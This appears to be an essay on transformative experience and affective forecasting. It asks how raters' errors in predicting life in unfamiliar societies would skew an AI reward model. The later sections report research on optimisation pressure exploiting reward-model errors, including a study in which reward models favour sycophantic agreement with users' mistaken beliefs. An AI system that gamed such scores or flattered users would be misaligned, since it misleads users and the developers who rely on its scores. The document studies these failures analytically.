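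Step 3 is the claim that a person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Step 5 is the separate claim that some experiences change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches and changes a person in these ways, but an experience can do one without the other. A first taste of Vegemite, for example, teaches something new but leaves most people's values unchanged.

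Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has an example of the opposite kind. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if that happens. He may be able to picture the rich man he would become quite well, but he objects to letting that man's preferences count as his own.

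Both claims differ from the biases psychologists measure. When healthy people predicted a bad mood on dialysis, researchers could compare the prediction with patients' reports, and better information could have made it more accurate. Paul doubts that someone who has never had a child can have good grounds for any forecast of how having one would feel, even a forecast that turns out to be correct.

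Studies of projection bias treat a person's later tastes as the right ones to predict. A woman without this bias would predict her later tastes perfectly, but she would still have to decide whether to choose by those tastes or by her current ones.

In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) tried to test the claim about knowledge. They reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should make larger errors in predicting how they will feel. Among the studies in Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, they classed four as covering transformative experiences and 44 as covering ordinary ones. The average error was almost identical, with effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.70. They concluded that Paul's main argument is mistaken, provided that forecasts of happiness measure what she had in mind.

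Four studies can't support that conclusion. The statistical test used the number of participants instead of the number of studies, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. Similar average errors also don't show that relative accuracy was the same in both kinds of study. And the comparison doesn't address changing preferences. Following the same people through a change would be more informative. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, set out to do this by surveying expectant parents before and after the birth.

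### Asking someone who has done it

An obvious reply to Paul is that people can ask others who have had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, even without knowing what the experience will be like. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), the three philosophers call Paul's argument from new experiences fallacious. They think her later work raises problems for decision theory, but only familiar ones.

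Some evidence suggests that a stranger's report can be more useful than one's own imagination. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested this in 2009 with five-minute speed dates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the experiment. Some women predicted how much they would enjoy a date after seeing the man's photograph and profile. Others made their prediction knowing only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each group then saw the information it had missed, so both had the same information before the date. The women who had relied on a stranger's rating made errors about half as large. Even so, 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would help them predict their enjoyment of a future date better than a stranger's rating would.

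In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a peer judged them to have the least flattering of three personality types. Some had read descriptions of the types, and others knew only how one student had felt after receiving that judgment. All the students then received the same judgment. Time (2009) reported that prediction errors were 63 per cent smaller among students who had relied on the other student's reaction.

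These were brief events, and only 25 women made forecasts in the dating experiment. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes the researchers' explanation that another person's report is a better guide than one's own imagination if people react similarly and imagine the event badly, and a worse guide if the opposite is true. One stranger's opinion of Vegemite is not much help, for example, because people react to it differently.

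The report also has to be recent. Gilbert told Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that people are poor at remembering how happy they were. What they are reporting on may also have changed. Gilbert suggested to Time that his first wife couldn't predict very well what his current wife would experience, because he was quite different with each. He then laughed and said he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studied.

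Averages can mislead too. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't assume her chance is 50 per cent. Future parents are in a similar position, since they don't know which of their traits will matter. When Paul reviewed the evidence, many measures suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average than people without children. But the results were mixed, and they couldn't show who would be an exception.

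Even a good report of how others feel may not persuade people. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, to predict how happy they would be after a year with a medical condition. Some learned that ten people with the condition had rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average.

| What people knew | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|
| A description of kidney disease and dialysis | 3.83 |
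| The description and the patients' rating | 4.36 |
| The patients' rating, without the name of the disease | 5.69 |

The rating raised people's predictions, but much less when they also had a description to imagine. Their caution may have been reasonable with a sample of ten, but in later studies with an invented disease, people discounted the ratings just as much when they supposedly came from 1,000 patients. So if residents of society A reported being happy, a rater who had also read a description of life there would probably discount their reports.

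Paul has another objection to relying on other people. She imagines Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one because statistics show that most parents are better off. Paul finds this bizarre, because Anne's own feelings about having a child play no part in the decision, but she accepts that it could be rational if the statistics were good enough. She therefore concludes only that people can't choose rationally by imagining what the experience will be like for them; they can still do so using evidence from others. That would still rule out the way most people decide whether to have a child, which is also the way the rater judges society A.

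A person can also evaluate some features of a life she hasn't lived. A future parent knows she will probably lose sleep and money. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon describes someone whose present life is so painful that a gender transition can be rational, even though she doesn't know exactly what it will be like. Paul answers that the unknown part of an experience may be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known about it. That is plausible for parenthood, but less so for McKinnon's example, where the known alternative is terrible.

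### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that a woman deciding whether to become a parent ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become, instead of whether she would enjoy it. She can answer that before becoming a parent, because it depends on how much she values discovery. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, stresses that this value is the same whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

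That independence lets the proposal work without the missing input, but it also makes the proposal a poor guide. Going to war would reveal a great deal about what war is like, but few people would consider that a good enough reason to enlist. Wanting to find out what parenthood is like is also a strange main reason for having a child, because the child will still need care after the parent has found out. Paul could reply that the objection about children is a moral one, and that it applies equally to having a child for the sake of one's own happiness.

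The philosopher Agnes Callard points out that the value of discovery alone gives a person no way to compare two transformative options, such as becoming a parent or becoming a monk, because both would reveal something new.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew argues that a reformulated decision theory can meet Paul's challenges. He developed his answer to changing preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person should weight and combine the values of her past, present and future selves, much as a group might combine its members' preferences.

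In this invented example, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. Each self rates each life from 0 to 10. The future self in each column is the person she would be after making that choice.

| Self | Weight | Life with a child | Life without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 7 |
| Present | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Future | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |

Having a child scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.8, and staying childless scores 6.1, so she should stay childless. But if she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, having a child scores 6.3 and staying childless still scores 6.1.

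The method can also include uncertainty about how she will change. If evidence from other parents gives her an 80 per cent chance of rating life with a child at 9 and a 20 per cent chance of rating it at 3, the expected rating is 7.8. Having a child then scores 5.7 with the second set of weights, so she should stay childless after all.

Paul made two objections in a 2022 review. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, even though the woman is trying to decide about her own life. This objection matters less if the aim is only to be fair to everyone she might become. The second is that the numbers have to mean the same thing for every self, which is as hard to check as it is between patients and healthy people. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but it is still an open question whether any such method works.

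In this example, two people could agree about every rating and every probability and still make opposite choices because one gives slightly more weight to the future.

### Small steps and aspiration

Edna Ullmann-Margalit was more pessimistic than Pettigrew about finding a rational method. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she argued that some choices can't be undone and change the core beliefs and desires a person would normally use to compare options, which leaves the person with no settled standard for choosing. She thought people could still act reasonably by making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse, as when a couple lives together before marrying.

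This advice is sensible where a trial is possible, but nobody can have a child for a month as a trial. Small steps can also hide a large change. Having coffee with someone changes a person very little, and so does having dinner the week after. Yet after thirty years together, she may have become someone her younger self could not have imagined. Earlier steps altered the preferences behind each later choice, so she never chose the whole change. She may be able to turn back at any point but no longer want to.

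Callard thinks people often choose to change their values, and do so rationally. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people working towards a value they don't yet fully grasp. Someone learning to appreciate wine, for example, can't yet taste what an expert tastes. She knows she has only a vague idea of what she is missing, and she tastes more wines to improve it. Callard calls the learner's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she hasn't yet acquired. Callard thinks parenthood is usually less of a leap than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking about it and learning what it involves.

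This describes many real choices better than a sudden offer to become a vampire does. But it applies only to people who want the change, and the young Russian doesn't aspire to think like a rich man. Aspiring to a value also doesn't show that the value is worth having, since a gang recruit may aspire to be as ruthless as the gang's leader.

### Approval that the change produces

Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He approved of his choice, but he judged it by the preferences he had been afraid of acquiring.

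The same doubt applies to the vampires' enthusiasm. Their approval is good evidence that being a vampire is good for them only if they would be much less likely to approve if it were bad. Suppose 95 per cent would approve if it were good for them, and 90 per cent would approve even if it were bad. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely, and then heard one vampire's praise, should raise her estimate that it is good only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. Asking hundreds more wouldn't help much if the change itself might have made them all approve.

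Sometimes a person would later approve of whichever option she chose. Parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant can expect to love the particular person their child becomes either way. If they would be glad of either decision, their future gladness gives them no reason to prefer one. Elizabeth Harman has written about when "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason for a choice, and it doesn't seem to be one here.

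Change can also leave people unable to see what they have lost. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A man who has become callous may not regret it, because he no longer cares much about the people he treats badly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* mentions the possibility that people lose access to what experiences were like for them before they changed. If so, people may judge their old lives as poorly after the change as they judged their new lives beforehand.

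Some approval that follows a change in values should be taken seriously. Education changes what people value, and someone who has learned to see a cruelty she used to ignore has good reason to be glad that she changed. How the approval came about matters, because if she can point to something she noticed or understood, other people can examine it and may come to agree. If a pill had made her pleased with whatever happened, they would have nothing to examine. Many real cases fall between these two, including adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have.

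Governments face this problem when they steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, by arguing that they make people better off by their own judgment. But a nudge towards a transformative choice could pass that test by changing people so that they approve of it. Pettigrew therefore suggests judging nudges by his weighted combination of a person's selves, not by the later self alone.

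That takes the earlier self's values into account, but it doesn't distinguish a change of values made for good reasons from one caused by the pill. Suppose the woman deciding about a child could take the pill instead. Her past and present selves rate life on the pill at 1, and her future self would rate it at 10. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on her past, present and future selves, the pill scores 5.5, below the 6.1 for staying childless. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the pill scores 6.4 and ranks first. A developer who ranked societies by how much their residents approved of them would have the same problem, because a society could score well by training people to approve of it.

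## Whether findings about personal events apply to whole societies

Nearly every forecasting study is about something that happens to one person while the world around her stays the same. A student who fails an exam still has the same friends, town and laws. Society A differs from the rater's own in its work, and probably also in its schools, friendships, marriages and politics, so much of what helps the rater through a bad week now might not exist there.

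After the first generation, most residents of A would also have been born there. The rater imagines losing her job, but a resident who never expected to have one has no loss to recover from. The rater is also judging on behalf of other people, many of them unlike her. If she is rating how just or free A is, evidence about its residents' moods could not prove her wrong.

### A warmer climate and a decade of change

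Schkade and Kahneman began the California study with climate change in mind, because how people expect it to affect future generations may influence how urgent it seems and what they are willing to do about it. They expected the focusing illusion to make people exaggerate the harm by underestimating how well later generations would adapt.

The study doesn't settle that question, since it compared students in two existing regions, and living through a Michigan winter is not much like living through failed harvests or flooded cities. Loewenstein and Schkade asked whether governments should ignore fears of warming on the grounds that people will be happier than they expect, and answered that researchers knew far too little about forecasting errors to justify that.

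A 1997 study by George Loewenstein and Shane Frederick came closer to testing forecasts of social change. One group predicted how various changes would affect their wellbeing over the next ten years. Another group reported whether matching changes had happened in the past ten years and how those changes had affected them. The changes were environmental, such as the destruction of rainforest; social, such as more coffee shops or a lower risk of nuclear war; and personal, such as weight gain. The first group expected future changes to affect them much more than the second group thought past changes had.

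Studies of breakups and elections found errors in the same direction, but the comparison is rough. Anyone can predict how she would feel about gaining weight, but only people who have gained weight can report how it felt, and they may be those who mind it least. The people looking back could also be the ones who are wrong. Someone who has lived through a decade with less risk of nuclear war can't compare it with the more frightening decade she would otherwise have had, so she may think the change did little for her.

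Attention alone doesn't easily explain the result, because the questions drew both groups' attention to the same changes. Perhaps the people looking back could remember what else had happened in those ten years, while the people looking forward had only the change to think about.

### Feelings about a national tragedy and a city's smog

People sometimes predict very accurately how they will feel about an event that affects their whole country. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 American adults for ten years. Starting a few days after the attacks, participants rated their feelings about them on 5-point scales and predicted how they would feel one, two and seven years ahead. Their average predictions of sadness, fear and anger were 0.13 points too low after one year, showed no reliable error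 after two, and were 0.16 points too high after seven.

They also foresaw that fear would fade faster than anger. Just after the attacks they felt about equally afraid and angry, but they predicted that a year later their anger would exceed their fear by 0.50 points. The actual difference was 0.52. They were also good at predicting how their feelings would compare with other people's. Someone who predicted one more point of negative feeling than another person reported 0.61 points more after one year, and 0.84 more on the seven-year forecast.

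These people had a large advantage over a rater judging society A, because the event had already happened and they could start from how they felt about it. Doré and colleagues also asked about feelings towards the attacks themselves, which people usually predict better than their general mood. Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey completed all four. The study is good evidence that people can predict how they will go on feeling about a shared tragedy, but it provides little evidence of how well they would predict daily life in a country that the tragedy had changed.

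Forecasts of an unfamiliar environment were less accurate. In *Anticipated and experienced emotions in environmental risk perception*, Böhm and Pfister (2008) recruited 101 people in Germany who were about to make their first visit to Bangkok, where the air is polluted, or Australia, where the ozone layer is thinner. Before leaving, the travellers predicted how the problem would affect them, and at the end of their stay they reported how it had.

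| | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok: negative feelings (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.95 |
| Bangkok: positive feelings (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Bangkok: effect on quality of life (−5 to +5) | −1.09 | −2.00 |
| Australia: negative feelings (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Australia: positive feelings (1 to 7) | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Australia: effect on quality of life (−5 to +5) | −0.49 | −0.74 |

The travellers to Bangkok found the smog worse than expected, while the small differences for Australia could have been due to chance, so neither group showed the impact bias. Böhm and Pfister suggest that if people exaggerate the pain of a personal failure partly to motivate themselves, they have less reason to do so when a harm has many causes and they can't control it. This explanation would apply to many features of a society.

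A simpler explanation is that the travellers had pictured cleaner air. They underestimated both how much the smog would affect their quality of life and how strongly they would feel about it, and visitors have little time to get used to it. The study also included 55 people who weren't travelling but imagined the same trips, and they predicted worse reactions than the travellers did. Böhm and Pfister couldn't explain this difference. A rater is more like the people who weren't travelling, since she also imagines a situation she isn't about to experience.

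### What people expect future residents to be like

Someone imagining a future society also has to imagine the people in it. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 participants across eight studies to picture 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or success in limiting climate change. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, technology, and people's character and values. Only their expectations of how warm and moral people would be were consistently linked to whether they supported the change now.

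Bain and colleagues did not test whether these predictions were right, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already favour a policy may assume it will make everyone nicer. But if people do judge futures this way, a rater's low score for society A may come from picturing its residents as cold and selfish. According to *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, people across cultures expect society to become more competent but less warm and benevolent. A rater with this expectation might dislike almost any description of the future, even if she could predict her own feelings perfectly.

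### Expecting AI and living with it

The spread of AI is a social change that people can predict and then experience, but studies so far cover only small parts of it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with an AI and with a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other.

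The 529 people who talked to an AI found it much more supportive than they had expected (an effect size of 0.91). On average, people who talked to a stranger got about as much support as they had expected, but those who had wanted a human partner got less than they had expected. People overestimated how judgmental both partners would be, especially the human.

An earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), suggests that such errors may shrink as people become familiar with the technology. In a 2023 experiment, 54 people expected to score 43.6 out of 100 for loneliness after chatting with an AI for 15 minutes, but they scored 34.5. A year later, people predicted that each daily session with a newer model would reduce their loneliness by 4.4 points, and others who did the sessions reported an average drop of 5.9. This 1.5-point gap was statistically reliable only in a test that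 treated each person's seven daily answers as coming from different people.

Even if people enjoy a conversation with an AI more than they expected, that doesn't show that they are too pessimistic about a society in which everyone confides in AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a human peer, although the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand. Someone could correctly report that talking to an AI helps and still be lonelier than she would have been if her friends had been easier to reach.

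Larger surveys have a different weakness. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes a December 2025 survey in which an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users about their hopes and concerns. The news site DIGIT reported that the benefits people named tended to come from experience, while their concerns tended to be hypothetical. Those concerns could still be accurate, because a slow harm, such as losing the ability to think for oneself, would be hypothetical for years before anyone experienced it. The survey also recorded hopes, fears and experiences in the same interview, so it couldn't test anyone's earlier forecast.

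### Attention when everything differs

The focusing illusion seems among the forecasting errors most likely to carry over to judgments about whole societies. The rater may overweight having no job less than students overweighted California's climate, because having no job would matter more. But she is also likely to be wrong about everything the description of A leaves out.

Suppose residents of A are 2 points more satisfied with their free time than residents of B but 2 points less satisfied with their friendships, because people in B make many of their friends at work. Free time has a weight of 0.1 in overall satisfaction and friendship a weight of 0.3, so residents of A are less satisfied overall by 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points. The description mentions only the free time. The rater gives free time a weight of 0.3 and assumes that friendships are the same in both societies, so she expects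 A to be better by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. If someone corrected the weight to 0.1, she would still expect A to be better by 0.2 points.

The exercise that helped football fans wouldn't correct this, because the rater would fill in the missing parts of A from her own life. Her rating might become less extreme, but she still wouldn't know that people in A have fewer friends.

### Coping when there is nothing to recover from

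Immune neglect should strongly affect predictions about the first people who move from B to A, since they would lose their jobs and have to come to terms with it. It should only weakly affect predictions about people born in A, who have no such loss to come to terms with. But the rater can still misjudge them by imagining her own shock on arrival and assuming that they feel it every day. She could make the same mistake about A's advantages, since a guaranteed income is much more exciting to someone who has never had one.

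People can know that feelings fade and still leave this out of their forecasts. Loewenstein and Schkade describe an unpublished study in which Kahneman and Schkade asked how features of a new town would affect a couple who had to move there. People who rated both the first few months and the third year expected some feelings to fade, such as the relief of getting away from an obnoxious relative. But when separate groups each rated only one period, their answers were the same for both. Like those groups, a rater who gives a single score for life in society A doesn't compare periods, and the question doesn't even specify a year.

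Some evidence suggests that people can cope when nearly all their surroundings change at once. In a 1982 study by Peter Suedfeld and colleagues, several prisoners in solitary confinement recalled fearing that they would deteriorate mentally or physically. Many found the first 72 hours hard but said confinement was quite tolerable after that. Their memories of what they had feared may be unreliable, though, and people can get used to conditions that are harming them.

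People may make the opposite error about irritations that recur every day, and overestimate how well they will adapt. In another 1982 study, Neil Weinstein interviewed people living beside a new highway 4 months and 16 months after it opened. At first, 44 per cent thought they would eventually adjust to the noise and 30 per cent thought they wouldn't. A year later, only 26 per cent still thought they would adjust and 52 per cent thought they wouldn't, while the share who weren't annoyed had fallen from 21 to 16 per cent. If life in A involved constant surveillance or repeated disputes with automated offices, a rater who assumed that people get used to anything might rate A too highly.

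### Tastes formed somewhere else

Projection bias should strongly affect predictions about whole societies, and the errors could be larger than in the studies of snacks and coats. In the formula for projection bias, the error equals α times the difference between how much someone would enjoy a thing with her present tastes and how much she will enjoy it with her future ones. If α is 0.4, a difference of 1 point makes the forecast wrong by 0.4 points, and a difference of 5 points makes it wrong by 2. Growing up in another society would change a person's tastes much more than a week does. The rater is also predicting for other people, and in the experiment on tedious work, people projected their own state onto others more than onto their future selves.

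Even brief experience can change what people want. Shi and colleagues found that 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI for five minutes would choose an AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. In their 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

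People may also underestimate how much those around them would influence their own behaviour. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people whether they would have given the electric shocks in his obedience experiments, most thought they would have refused, even though they knew most participants had obeyed. A rater who imagines herself as a dissident in society A may be making the same mistake.

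Projection bias is less certain for political values. Loewenstein and Schkade report that young people expect their political views to become more rigid with age, but studies that followed people over time did not find this increase in rigidity. The young people expected too much change, which is the opposite of projection bias. If living in a society would change someone's values, a developer still has to decide whether that person's old or new values should count.

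### Losses that residents never had

A rater who has grown up with jobs sees their absence in A as a loss, while someone born in A would be more likely to see a move to B as losing her free days. Because people overpredict how much a loss will hurt, the rater's judgment should be strongly biased against A, and a resident of A should be biased against B in the same way. The rater's error could even be larger than those in the gambling experiments, because the losing gamblers did lose some money, whereas most residents of A never suffer the loss she is imagining.

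Overpredicted regret should matter less for whole societies than for personal events. A nurse who changes jobs can blame herself if it goes badly, but nobody in society A chose to be born there. The rater may dread being responsible for choosing a bad society, but her regret wouldn't make life in A any worse.

People can also fail to anticipate shared losses. The travellers to Bangkok didn't foresee how much they would mind the smog, perhaps because people rarely think about clean air while they have it. A rater could similarly overlook something she has always taken for granted, such as being able to appeal to a person when an official decision goes wrong.

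### Reports that no one can give

No study can measure how wrong raters are about society A, because nobody has lived there. Even *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), a review of how people get used to things, covers eight areas, such as noise, imprisonment, disability and increases in wealth, but no whole societies. Researchers could measure the errors people make about each feature of A separately, but they couldn't safely add them up. A free Tuesday is pleasant if one's friends are free too and may be lonely if they aren't, so the error about free time depends on what else is true of the society.

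Existing studies are therefore better evidence that people will make errors than of how large those errors will be. Attention and projection probably distort most ratings of unfamiliar societies, but they can make some features seem worse than they would feel and others better. If a developer raised every low rating by the amount people overestimate the pain of a breakup, some ratings would become less accurate.

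Researchers could learn more by recording forecasts now and checking them later. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, 64 per cent of Americans were worried about job loss from AI and 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves. Asking the same people in ten years how these things had affected them would test forecasts about a changing society much better than a five-minute conversation does. But researchers could collect reports only from the society that people end up living in, so if it resembles B, they would still have no reports from A for comparison.

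## How prediction errors pass into a reward model

We can work out what a value model would learn from a particular kind of error in the ratings, even without reports from residents of society A.

Suppose raters judge futures only by how they expect life there to feel. Let u be the lived value of a future, meaning the average feeling its residents would report on a scale from 0 to 10, and let e be the raters' error. Their forecast is then

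f = u + e

A reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula learns only differences between scores. If one point of forecast corresponds to one point of score, the difference it learns between futures A and B is

f(A) − f(B) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The difference between the predicted scores of two futures is the difference in their lived value plus the difference between the prediction errors. If raters score every future two points too low, the errors cancel and the model learns what it would have learned from perfect forecasts.

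### When the ranking survives and when it flips

Raters might exaggerate every effect by the same factor. Suppose they treat a life of 5 as normal and overestimate every departure from it by half. They forecast a future with a lived value of 6 at 6.5, and one with a lived value of 7 at 8. The ranking is still right, but the model will predict that 82 per cent of raters choose the better future, instead of the 73 per cent it would predict from accurate forecasts.

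Uniform exaggeration can still change a choice when raters weigh feelings against something they don't exaggerate. If future C would feel 2 points better than future D, but raters think D's greater fairness is worth 2.5 points, they should choose D. If they exaggerate the difference in feeling by half, to 3 points, they will choose C.

Errors that vary from one future to another can do more damage. In this invented example, raters judge a familiar future correctly and an unfamiliar one much too harshly.

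| | Lived value | Error | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar future | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar future | 7 | −3 | 4 |

The model learns that the familiar future is 2 points better, so it predicts that about 88 per cent of raters will prefer it. The familiar future's lived value is 1 point lower, and if raters had known this, only about 27 per cent would have preferred it. The ranking flips because the raters' errors favour the familiar future by 3 points, which is more than the unfamiliar future's 1-point advantage.

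Nobody has measured such errors for whole futures, but errors about smaller things clearly vary in size. In the diary study by Moeck and colleagues, weekly forecasts were much less accurate for negative feelings than for positive ones. Coleman argues that people most undervalue hard-to-imagine problems that sufferers don't get used to. Futures also differ in how vividly they are described, how much they would change people's tastes and how easily people would adapt to them, and each of these differences could affect the error.

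Evidence of relative accuracy is only partly reassuring here. Many of those correlations measure whether the people who expect to be most upset by an event are the ones most upset when it happens. Training a value model requires forecasts that rank different futures correctly, and people's forecasts could be accurate in the first sense without being accurate in the second.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

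Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of errors that vary randomly between raters. In the example, though, everyone underrates the unfamiliar future, so more ratings would give the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The share choosing the familiar future would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 88 per cent with 100 raters, and within about 0.3 points with 10,000.

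The familiar future can be chosen more often even if only some raters make the mistake. Suppose half the raters correctly forecast the unfamiliar future at 7 and the other half forecast it at 4. Raters would still choose the familiar future about 57 per cent of the time, because the mistaken raters see a bigger difference between the two futures than the correct ones do and so choose more consistently. The familiar future is chosen more often as long as more than about 38 per cent of raters make the mistake.

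Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about raters whose work distresses them. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of ratings come from people whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, however many ratings the developer collects. They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters may provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't study actual raters.

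Testing the reward model on new ratings wouldn't reveal an error that raters share. If the new raters make the same mistake, the model will predict their ratings well and appear accurate.

### What happens when an AI system pursues the score

The error matters more once a developer trains an AI system to recommend futures that score highly. Such training usually includes a penalty for changing the system too much. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's score and λ is the strength of the penalty.

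Suppose the system starts out equally likely to recommend the familiar and the unfamiliar future. After training, it recommends the familiar one 88 per cent of the time with λ at 1, and 98 per cent with λ at 0.5, which lets training change its behaviour more. If it had been trained on the lived values, those figures would have been 27 per cent and 12 per cent. Stronger training would therefore have improved the system if the scores were right, but with these scores it makes the system worse.

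When a system can search through many futures, overrated ones are a bigger danger than underrated ones. If the system overlooks an underrated future, it may find another that is nearly as good, but an overrated future can get the highest rating because of its error. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a general version of this problem, called the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to lead to disappointment even if the estimates are right on average.

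For example, suppose ten futures all have a lived value of 6, and the forecast errors are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast will be about 7.5 on average. With 1,000 futures it will be about 9.2, but the chosen future will still have a lived value of 6. Because all the futures are equally good in this case, the only loss is the expectation of something better.

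A bad option that raters greatly overrate can cause a real loss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with a probability of 49 per cent. Their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.62 and 0.48, so the better one scores higher. The third has a probability of only 2 per cent and a quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature gives it the highest score, 0.64.

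The table shows what follows from these numbers if the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Outputs drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it usually picks the better of the common outputs. With 100 draws, the rare bad output is usually among them and gets the highest score. The score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was still improving.

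The harm from these errors depends on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a weak problem when errors follow a normal distribution, but the harm could be unlimited when extreme errors are more common and their likelihood depends on how good the option really is. Nobody knows which pattern fits ratings of futures. Extreme overrating seems possible, because a short description can include a wonderful feature and leave out whatever would make life there miserable.

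Experimental evidence suggests that optimisation can amplify a bias in a reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which users expressed a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers drew more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

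They attribute the higher scores to human raters who favour agreement, though they didn't test the people whose ratings trained these reward models. They could identify the bias because the questions had known answers, which a developer training on ratings of society A doesn't have.

### Raters' beliefs about a self-driving car

Mistaken predictions can affect ratings even when raters see the behaviour they are judging. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

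Dandekar and colleagues analysed answers from 138 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

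The difference makes sense if people were partly judging what the car would do next. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice only if the car can reliably stay in its lane.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how such beliefs affect training in a simple world with a goal and two cliffs. An agent that made no random moves earned an average of 7.92 points when the simulated rater knew this. When the rater wrongly assumed that the agent would act randomly half the time, the agent earned 3.47. Correct beliefs didn't always give the best result. An agent that acted randomly a tenth of the time did better with a rater who thought it never did (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

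In a simplified setting, if a rater misjudges the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained agent provably loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. With γ at 0.9, the agent could lose up to 10 points from an error of 1 point.

These raters were predicting a car's behaviour, not their own feelings. The study supports the claim that raters' predictions affect their preferences, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be when raters judge a whole society. A developer can correct raters' beliefs about a car by showing them how it really drives, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend, but nobody can show them daily life in A.

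### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

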